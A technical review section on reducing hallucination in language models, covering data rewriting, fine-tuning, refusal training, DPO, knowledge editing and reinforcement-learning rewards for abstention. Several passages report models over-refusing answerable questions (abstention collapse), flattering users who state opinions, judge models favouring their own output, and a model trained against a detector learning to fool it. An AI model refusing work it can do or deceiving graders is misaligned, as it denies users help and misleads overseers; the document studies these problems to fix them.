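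A new version of a model can even guess more often than the previous one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was 0.57 (57 on Artificial Analysis' scale), slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

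The extra wrong answers must have roughly cancelled out the extra correct ones. So the new version is better by accuracy, about the same at L = 1, and worse at L = 3. A company that switched from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 for work where errors are expensive could have ended up worse off, at least on questions the model answers from memory. But Mythos 5.1 was more faithful in simulated conversations, where Anthropic found that it misrepresented files, tool results and users' earlier messages less often than previous models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes version 5.2, which replaced Mythos 5.1 on November 9.

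### Which weaknesses have faded

New versions are released so often that many published findings about hallucination describe models no longer in use. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) measured how quickly findings about language models go out of date. They retested 50 widely cited claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026, and they called the claim expired if a fifth or less was left.

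By that standard 22 claims had expired and 17 had weakened. Eight persisted and three had grown stronger.

One outdated claim is that language models often invent references, though some recent models still do. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely made up a reference. This result fits Kalai and Vempala's view that invented titles are not statistically inevitable.

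Current models have also overcome the weakness at counting letters that DeepSeek-V3 showed in 2025. They no longer abandon correct answers when a user challenges them, which suggests that asking a current model to reconsider its draft is less risky than older experiments imply. They still hallucinate about niche subjects and invent names for software packages that don't exist, but less than earlier models did. This is roughly what one would expect if models are improving mainly by knowing more, because they learn rare facts last.

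One of the three effects that grew is a form of flattery. Models' praise for a piece of work now depends more on whether the user has said they like it. This does not show that models have become more sycophantic in general, because six of the eleven claims about sycophancy and deception expired. Tests such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience would not catch this flattery, since their questions have one correct answer and come from a user with no stated opinion.

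Models that act as judges favor their own output, and this bias has grown since researchers first described it. Kalai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the SimpleQA answers, including those of GPT-5, and the original AA-Omniscience used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as its grader. Both tests give the grader a reference answer, which leaves little room for favoritism when the answer is a date or a name. Longer answers are harder to grade. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that model judges sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions even in mathematics, and a developer who uses such a judge's grades to train a model rewards it for convincing errors.

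## Training data and supervised fine-tuning

A model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first step of post-training, then trains it to imitate good responses to example requests. Developers can reduce hallucination at both stages, but some obvious ways of adding knowledge increase it.

### Cleaning the data and rewriting rare facts

Developers clean pretraining data mainly by filtering out unreliable pages and by deduplication, which removes extra copies of the same text. Filtering leaves the model fewer falsehoods to imitate, but it cannot prevent errors about facts that appear only once in the data, since models make these errors even when the data is error-free. Deduplication can lead to more of these errors. If a birthday appears only on three copies of one page, deleting two of them means the model sees that birthday only once.

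Repeating a page word for word in the training data doesn't help a model learn its facts much. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, trained Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 SimpleQA questions. Repetition raised its accuracy on those questions from 7% to only 16%.

The researchers' own method, Active Reading, has two steps. The model first proposes ways to study an article, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to related ones. It then applies each proposal separately, producing many different texts about the same facts, and the researchers train on these texts. They compared Active Reading with simpler kinds of rewriting, using about 4 billion generated words for each method, and also tested it on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings.

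| What the 8B model received | Wikipedia questions correct | FinanceBench correct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7% | 6% |
| Original documents, repeated | 16% | 10% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 18% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% | 17% |
| Active Reading | 63% | 27% |
| No extra training, but the right document with each question | 66% | 44% |

Active Reading's advantage seems to come from variety. The generated questions and answers covered the tested facts slightly more often than the Active Reading texts did, but they were much more alike.

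The gains shrink as the body of knowledge grows. When Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions dropped sharply. The errors were plausible. When asked who won a certain engineering award in 2010, for example, one partly trained model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. A higher learning rate and more ordinary pretraining text restored the lost accuracy. The team then rewrote all 6 million articles into a trillion tokens and trained WikiExpert-8B, which answered 23.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 17.1% for Llama 3.1 405B, a model fifty times its size. WikiExpert-8B still guessed wrongly or abstained on the other 76.5%.

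*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that further pretraining on a small set of documents is ineffective until one expands them into a larger synthetic collection. *SPA* (2026) also takes this approach. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) suggests that generated questions and answers help because they teach a model to use facts as well as store them. All of these methods need a document that states the fact, and they will teach the model any error in that document just as efficiently.

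### How fine-tuning can teach a model to guess

People or other models write the responses used in fine-tuning, so these often contain facts that the base model never learned. For example, a question might ask where Benedict is and have the answer "Hubbard County", which the base model may not have learned.

1. The base model has no stored link between the two names. It gives the answer a low probability, so the training loss is high.
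2. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The quickest gain comes from a general pattern, which is to answer any question of this form with a place name. That helps a little on every unfamiliar example.
3. After many passes over the data, the model memorizes "Hubbard County" itself. This changes parameters that also store other facts.
4. The finished model gives confident place names for towns it has no information about, and gets wrong some places it used to get right.

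In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, and the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions drifted towards an even split between B and C. When the answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A to D, the predictions drifted towards an even split among all four. The model still answered familiar questions mostly correctly in both cases.

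Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the effect of the third step on PaLM 2-S, a Google model also from 2023. They sampled 170 answers to each question and called a fact unknown if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. With a half-and-half mixture, test accuracy was 43.0% at its best point, after five to ten passes, and 38.8% after 50 passes, when the model had memorized everything. A simple formula fits the results across all mixtures:

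test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × known share learned − 8.3 × unknown share learned

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set, so each unknown fact the model learned did slightly more harm than a known one did good. Learning where unfamiliar places are could also increase errors on other kinds of question, such as who founded a company.

Stopping training early or deleting the unknown examples avoided most of this harm. But stricter filtering, which kept only facts that the model always got right, produced only 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% from training on facts it got right some of the time.

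These experiments used a single old model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. As the smallest model learned 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on facts it had previously known well fell from 93% to 78%. Training on known facts alone caused no such decline.

They traced the loss to interference between similar names. In one experiment, they taught the model countries for invented places such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Learning a million of these facts lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points. Learning a million facts about random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", lowered it by at most 4 points, although the model learned them equally well. The model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece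 also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece.

A general habit of guessing cannot explain this difference, because the random identifiers are just as unfamiliar as the invented names. However, this result doesn't refute Kang and colleagues, because they studied guesses about facts the model never had, whereas Kaplan and colleagues counted only facts it had lost. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause both kinds of error.

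Two remedies greatly reduced the forgetting. In self-distillation, developers freeze a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalize later versions when their output probabilities move away from the copy's. This cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. To teach only a format or style, developers can instead update just the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. The model then learned about 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. On Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, accuracy fell by 7.4 points with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only updates, so forgetting is smaller with realistic data but still present.

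A third option is to rewrite the training examples. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each training response into atomic claims and asked the base model five questions about every claim, twice each. They kept the claims that the base model recalled consistently and used another model to remove the rest. They then fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on either the original or the rewritten responses and asked it for 500 biographies.

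| Training responses | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (calculated) | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 |
| Rewritten | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 |

In the biographies, unsupported claims fell by more than three quarters, but the amount of correct information fell by half. The trade-off was better on a broader set of 500 topics, where unsupported claims fell by about half and supported ones by a quarter. The biographies' score on FActScore, a widely used measure, rose from 34% to 76%, but this overstates the improvement because the test counted every refusal as a perfectly accurate answer.

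### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Unknown facts can also serve as lessons in abstention. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced a procedure for this called refusal-aware tuning:

1. Ask the model every question in the training set.
2. Compare its answers with the reference answers.
3. Keep the reference answer where the model was right, and replace it with "I don't know" where the model was wrong.
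4. Fine-tune the model on the relabelled set.

(The main version of R-Tuning keeps every reference answer and appends "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Replacing the answer is a variant that later researchers commonly use.)

Here is the procedure on five questions. The last four, with the answers shown, come from Gekhman and colleagues' tests of PaLM 2-S.

| Question | Reference answer | Model's answer | New training target |
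|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes |
| What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | Belmopan | I don't know |
| What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | Film director | I don't know |
| Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | Louisiana | I don't know |

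Only the Benedict question was beyond the model's knowledge. The model named Punta Gorda when prompted differently, and its sampled answers about McGrew included "journalist". A single probe does not detect this knowledge, so the training teaches the model to decline two questions it could sometimes answer. The two questions about capitals have nearly identical wording, but the target for one is an answer and for the other a refusal. This may lead the model to decline questions about other capitals that it knows well.

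Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report such over-refusal in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, where basic refusal-aware tuning lowered accuracy from 45% to 29% on the trivia set TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They attribute this to conflicting labels on similar questions and to labels that go out of date during training. When they briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts it already knew, it improved on 69% of the questions it had been getting mostly wrong. Their method, CRaFT, samples ten answers to each open-ended question and does a similar short round of fine-tuning before the refusal training. It discards "unknown" questions on which the model improves, then trains on the most consistent right answers and the least consistent wrong ones.

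The method can still be useful despite over-refusal. When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled their unknown examples, the model answered 59% of test questions and got 62% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% before. Under the scoring rule discussed earlier, this improves the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the credit for a right one. Relabelling also prevented the decline from long training, since accuracy on the answered questions was still 62% after 50 passes.

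"I don't know" labels have to be on questions that are unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues trained one model with the labels on unfamiliar questions and another with the same number of labels placed regardless of familiarity. The first abstained more as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained at about the same rate on all of them. Examples of refusal also apparently have little effect if the other examples still teach the model to guess. In 2026, Becker and colleagues put the same 302 refusals into two training sets, one in which all the factual claims in the other responses were known to the model and one in which only half were. The model trained on the first set declined to write 214 of 500 biographies, and the model trained on the second declined 13.

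Even with well-placed labels, models still answer some questions wrongly instead of declining them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers that have no basis in the model's knowledge of a subject from those that draw on real associations with it. "Belmopan" looks like the second kind when given as an answer about Toledo District, since it is the capital of Belize, where the district is located. Models that had learned to refuse questions that led to the first kind of error declined only 28% of those that led to the second. Training directly on the second kind raised this to 33%, because these errors share no internal pattern for the model to learn.

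### Training on preferences between answers

Long answers usually mix true and false claims, so replacing the whole answer with "I don't know" throws away too much. Preference training compares two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built such comparisons without human labels:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt, for example ten short biographies of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma.
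2. Have another model split each answer into atomic claims.
3. Score every claim, either by checking it against Wikipedia or by turning it into a question, sampling 20 answers, and taking the share that agree with the most common one.
4. Average the claim scores for each answer.
5. Pair the answers, mark the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred, and drop ties. Ten answers give up to 45 pairs.
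6. Train the model on the pairs.

The last step uses an algorithm from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), known as DPO, which needs no separate reward model. It minimizes this loss:

loss = −average of log σ( β × [ log( π(w | x) ÷ π₀(w | x) ) − log( π(l | x) ÷ π₀(l | x) ) ] )

- x is the prompt, w the preferred answer and l the rejected one.
- π(w | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to w after x.
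- π₀ is the same probability from a frozen copy of the starting model.
- β is a positive number. Larger values keep the model closer to the frozen copy.
- σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
- The average runs over all pairs, and the logarithms are natural.

At the start, the model and its copy agree, so the bracket is zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of w and halves the probability of l, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

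Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B, the Wikipedia version reduced false claims per biography from 5.2 to 2.0 and raised correct ones from 12.2 to 17.1. On medical questions, false claims fell from 6.8 to 3.5 and correct ones rose slightly. Human checkers confirmed the improvement on the older Llama 1, rating 85% of claims in biographies correct, up from 58%. The version that relies on agreement between samples also reduced false claims, to 2.1 per biography, but correct ones fell slightly. Like other methods that compare answers, it gives a high score to a misconception that the model repeats every time.

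The loss also compares only whole answers. If an answer with seven true claims out of ten is preferred to one with six, training also makes the preferred answer's three false claims more likely. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) addresses this by adding pairs that each concern a single fact, which improved factuality with almost every preference algorithm tested. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies DPO to faithfulness errors, combining several automatic measures to choose the better summary.

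In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed that ordinary post-training often increases false claims, so they changed both of its stages. For prompts that ask for facts, they fine-tuned the model on its own answers instead of human-written ones, then applied factuality-aware DPO. They reported that responses became more factual and that the model followed instructions no worse. The first stage seems to contribute little, though. When Becker and colleagues tested it alone on Qwen 3 4B, 34% of claims in biographies were supported, compared with 36% after standard fine-tuning. FLAME doesn't check the model's answers before training on them, so it also trains on the model's errors.

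DPO can also change how often a model answers. Becker and colleagues tested published versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B from before and after DPO. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 31% to 46%, but the number of requests the model declined, out of 500, rose from 9 to 200. On the broader set of topics, the share of supported claims fell slightly. Many developers follow DPO with online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new answers for scoring.

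### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing changes selected parameters so that the model gives a new answer about one fact, such as the name of a country's new president, without retraining on a large dataset. It suits a short list of known errors. But *EtCon* (2025) points out that many tests of these edits supply the correct preceding words while checking the new answer, and that edits can pass them yet fail when the model writes freely.

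Side effects also accumulate with repeated edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that these edits gradually disrupt the directions in the model's weight matrices that its general abilities depend on most. AlphaEdit is designed to protect unrelated knowledge, yet 1,000 edits with it reduced Qwen2.5-7B to chance level on the general knowledge test MMLU, according to *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026). The same paper found that editing can disturb how a model weighs supplied documents against its memory, even on facts nobody edited, which is a serious drawback for a system that also uses retrieval.

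Newer methods do better. Zhang and colleagues' REVIVE, which protects those directions, largely preserved general abilities over as many as 20,000 edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) teaches new facts through stories, and the model lost only a little earlier material over five rounds of updates. But 20,000 edits is still few compared with the 6 million articles that Active Reading covered. Someone also has to find each error before correcting it, and correcting one person's birthday does not fix errors in other people's.

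## Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and admitted ignorance

Knowledge editing corrects one fact at a time, whereas reinforcement learning can change how a model responds whenever it lacks a fact. The training does this by scoring the model's own attempts, including its guesses and refusals.

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same question several times, and a program or another model scores each answer. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. The strength of the push is called the advantage:

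advantage = (answer's score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model's output probabilities, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

Developers of reasoning models typically award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which can make a model less likely to abstain but never more likely. Suppose a model tries a hard question four times and produces one lucky guess, one wrong answer and two replies of "I don't know". The average score is 0.25, so the lucky guess has a normalized advantage of +1.73 and the other three replies have −0.58 each. Training therefore discourages the abstentions exactly as much as the wrong answer. If the lucky guess had also been wrong, all four replies would have scored 0 and training would have changed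 nothing.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition math problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, and tested them on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. None of the four trained models refused more than 16% of the questions on any of three such tests. One problem had more than one solution because the researchers had deleted the condition that a list of consecutive whole numbers starts at 1. A trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

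To fix this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school math and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems, but stayed at 72% on a third math test. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to refuse until the unanswerable share reached 30%.

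The 99% figure is limited evidence about factual hallucinations. The experiment did not measure how often the model also refused factual questions it could have answered, because all the answerable test questions were about math. Also, nobody can answer a problem with a missing condition, whereas most factual hallucinations concern questions that have an answer the model doesn't know.

### Three scores instead of two

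Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, changed the reward itself:

- correct answer: +1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −1

This is the scoring rule with L = 1 from the section on measurement, now used in training. The four replies above would score 1, −1, 0 and 0, with advantages of +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0, so training no longer makes the abstentions less likely. If every attempted answer in a group is wrong, the abstentions score above average and become more likely.

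The researchers trained on questions from one benchmark, CRAG, and tested on CRAG and three others, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B as shares of all questions. R-Tuning is the refusal-aware fine-tuning described in the previous section.

| Training | Correct, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
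| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

From memory, TruthRL removed about 60% of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by one point. Its accuracy was six to eight points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward. TruthRL also carried over to new tasks better than R-Tuning. On grade-school math, which neither model was trained on, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91% of the problems, while the TruthRL model abstained on 3% and answered 85% correctly.

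Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstaining, and concluded that zero works best. That conclusion depends on how they measured success. With half a point, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 75% confidence, the same threshold as for L = 3. The resulting model got 50.5% of CRAG questions right and 15.8% wrong, against 56.6% and 19.4% for the standard version. The standard version scores higher at L = 1, the measure they used, but the more cautious one does better once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.7 times the reward for a right one. Developers should therefore choose the reward for abstaining according to how much harm errors do.

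### Rewarding accurate confidence

A three-valued reward forces each reply to be either an answer or a refusal. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give an answer together with its confidence, a number between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, uses this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. A correct answer given with 80% confidence earns 0.96. A wrong one loses 0.64 at 80% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

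A model can't increase this reward by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, even though that makes the penalty zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The popular logarithmic penalty can instead favor a deliberately wrong answer. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0.

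Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, after removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of them. Calibration error runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
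| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

So the confidence term lowered accuracy by about one point on familiar questions and not at all elsewhere. On unfamiliar tests, though, the stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. RLCR also doesn't reduce hallucinations directly, since the model still answers every question and got 38% of the familiar ones wrong. It helps when an operator withholds answers below a chosen confidence level, or when software uses the stated confidence to choose among several answers. Damani and colleagues tested the second use and found that votes weighted by confidence beat a plain majority vote.

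### Rewards for long answers

A biography can contain dozens of claims, and a single judgment of the whole text gives little information about which ones training should change. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, RLFH, that splits a response into atomic claims, judges each one and turns the judgments into many small rewards. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead proposes a binary reward based on retrieved evidence.

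If the reward is the share of claims that are true, an answer with nine true claims and one false one earns 0.9, and adding more true claims raises the score even if the false one stays. An all-or-nothing reward gives the same answer 0 until the false claim is removed. Both rewards give full marks to an answer that makes only one claim, if that claim is true, so a developer has to reward completeness separately or the model may learn to say very little.

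Hu and colleagues' own method needs no outside evidence. They examined mistakes in the written reasoning of two small Qwen3 models and found that nearly 70% of the hallucinations concerned facts that the same model got right when asked separately. During training, their method compares each reasoning step with the model's other attempts at the problem and gives more credit to steps that agree with them. The gains on hallucination tests were small. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 52.4 on HaluEval, above the 51.1 from ordinary GRPO but below the 54.3 from a rival method that rewards factual steps.

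Checking every claim by web search becomes expensive in training because the model produces so many answers. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire replaced most of these checks with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They used Google's Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

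1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labels claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated.
2. One probe learns to find claims in the text, and another learns to estimate whether each claim is hallucinated.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Further probes estimate whether the retraction or correction resolves the problem. Their score, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, is the reward.

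Scoring 300 training steps this way cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 with Gemini and web search. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model, mostly through corrections to its answers. On its own, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrected claims themselves. The system also chose the best of 32 candidate corrections each time, which adds to the computation needed for every answer.

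The trained model made as many claims as before (about 63 per answer), so its improvement did not come from saying less. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU. The probes missed 44% of the hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those they caught.

Training against a detector can also teach a model to fool it. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and Gemini's grades confirmed that the answers had improved. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so an error that it consistently overlooks would not show up in the probes' output or in the grades.

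### When the model stops answering

Rewards that favor abstention over errors can go too far. The table shows three groups of four replies under the +1, 0, −1 reward.

| Replies | Scores | Advantage of the attempt | Advantage of each "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 3 abstentions | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 wrong, 3 abstentions | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 4 abstentions | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no attempt | 0 |

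When every reply in a group abstains, every score equals the group average, so the group provides no training signal, even if the model knows the answer. If a model attempts a question only 1% of the time, all the replies in a group will be abstentions 96% of the time.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at how models get into this state. Early in training, most groups that contain abstentions also contain wrong answers but no right ones. Abstaining scores above average in these groups, so the model learns to abstain more often before it has had a chance to find the right answers it could give. They call this the "abstention trap".

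One would expect the penalty for departing from the starting model to pull it back. In August 2026, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that it often can't. For a simplified model that first decides whether to answer, the push on that decision is

push = a × (1 − a) × [ p × (1 + L) − L − β × (v − v₀) ]

- a is the probability of answering, and v is the same probability expressed as log-odds.
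- v₀ is the value of v in the starting model.
- p is the chance that the answer is right, and L is the penalty for a wrong one.
- β is the strength of the pull towards the starting model.

The factor a × (1 − a) multiplies everything in the bracket. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. When the model rarely answers, the reward and the pull towards the starting model are therefore both weak, and the model gets stuck.

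In this analysis, collapse requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, different questions must share the parameters that control whether the model answers, and the model must be able to abstain during training. Because the parameters are shared, losing points on hard questions also trains the model to abstain on easy ones. As it abstains more, the average training score rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady improvement.

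Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse on Qwen2.5 1.5B. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. All three runs collapsed, and none did when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions. In a single run, a 7B model collapsed just as fast, almost never answered for about 6,000 steps and then recovered.

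GRPO can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation. If the −1 in the table's second row becomes −9, the average becomes −2.25 and the standard deviation 3.90, but the wrong answer's advantage is still −1.73. When a group has only one attempt, a developer who sets L = 9 to demand 90% confidence is therefore training the model to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. Discarding groups with identical scores and sampling new ones, a common fix for wasted computation, does not prevent the collapse either, because it skips the uninformative groups but leaves the average push per sampled answer unchanged.

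Their repair is to take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the operator withholds answers below a threshold once the system is in use. The reward resembles RLCR's but gives correctness more than the full weight it has there:

reward = α × c + 1 − (c − q)², with α greater than 1

At α = 1, as in RLCR, the incentive to find a better answer shrinks to zero as the chance of being right approaches zero. With α = 2, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The evidence is incomplete because Che and colleagues measured confidence with a small classifier applied to the model's internal state and did not test confidence that the model writes out itself.

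TruthRL avoided runaway refusal. Che and colleagues attribute this to its mild penalty and probably also to its training questions, on which a model that answers everything may not lose points.

### Four ways to keep a model answering

Other researchers keep abstention in training and adjust its reward. Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, estimates what the model knows from the group of replies sampled for each question. If at least one reply is correct, correct answers get +1 and everything else, including abstention, gets −1. If none is correct, abstaining gets +1 and a wrong answer gets −1. This reward alone would not prevent excessive abstention, since abstaining still gets the higher reward in every group without a correct reply. KARL therefore trains in two stages. The first uses the right-or-wrong reward for part of the data, so groups without a correct reply have no effect there and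 the model learns to retrieve what it knows. The second applies the new reward to all questions and turns persistent errors into abstentions.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, studied search agents, which look for evidence over several steps before answering. Refusing is much easier than searching. When they trained an agent from scratch with a fixed reward of just 0.05 for abstaining, it refused 99.9% of the questions. Their method, AWA-RL, sets the reward separately for each question:

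reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ − adjustment

Here p is how often an earlier version of the agent answered that question correctly, and γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. The adjustment lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected and raises it when the agent refuses too rarely. With γ = 1 and no adjustment, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when p is above 50%. With γ = 0.2, the setting that worked best, the threshold is about 25%.

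The table compares both methods with simpler rewards. KARL's results are for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. AWA-RL's are averages over three question sets for Qwen2.5 7B, which had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples. In KARL's comparison, the fixed reward for admitting ignorance is 0 and the reward for errors is −1. In AWA-RL's comparison, these rewards are 0.2 and 0.

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
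|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (KARL's test) | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Fixed reward for abstaining | 35% | 12% | 54% |
| KARL | 43% | 17% | 41% |
| Right or wrong (AWA-RL's test) | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| Fixed reward for abstaining | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| AWA-RL | 53% | 28% | 19% |

AWA-RL has the clearer advantage over the fixed reward, with four more correct answers per 100 questions and almost the same number of errors. KARL gained eight correct answers but also added five wrong ones, so it beats the fixed reward only if an error does less than about 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The tradeoff was better on biomedical questions, which KARL had not trained on, with 19 more correct answers and 5 or 6 more errors. KARL's estimate of what a model knows would be less reliable on multiple-choice questions, because with four options, eight random guesses include a correct one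 90% of the time.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the three scores but change the advantage. After GRPO computes the advantages, they add 1 − 2s to that of every abstention, where s is the share of correct attempts in the group. This raises the advantage of abstaining when most attempts fail and lowers it when most succeed. Putting the same term into the reward would also shift the group average and weaken the signal for rare correct answers, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points when they tried it. But the evidence that TIAR helps is weak. It beat the plain three-valued reward on 17 of 31 test sets in a single training run on 656 questions. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would still win on at least 17 more than a third of the time.

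In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model for explaining what is missing from an unanswerable question. For instance, if the task is to compute x² + y but y is never defined, the model should point that out. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points and a correct explanation adds another 0.7. A second model checks the explanation against a reference. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal −1. They report that their 3B model roughly matched much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions.

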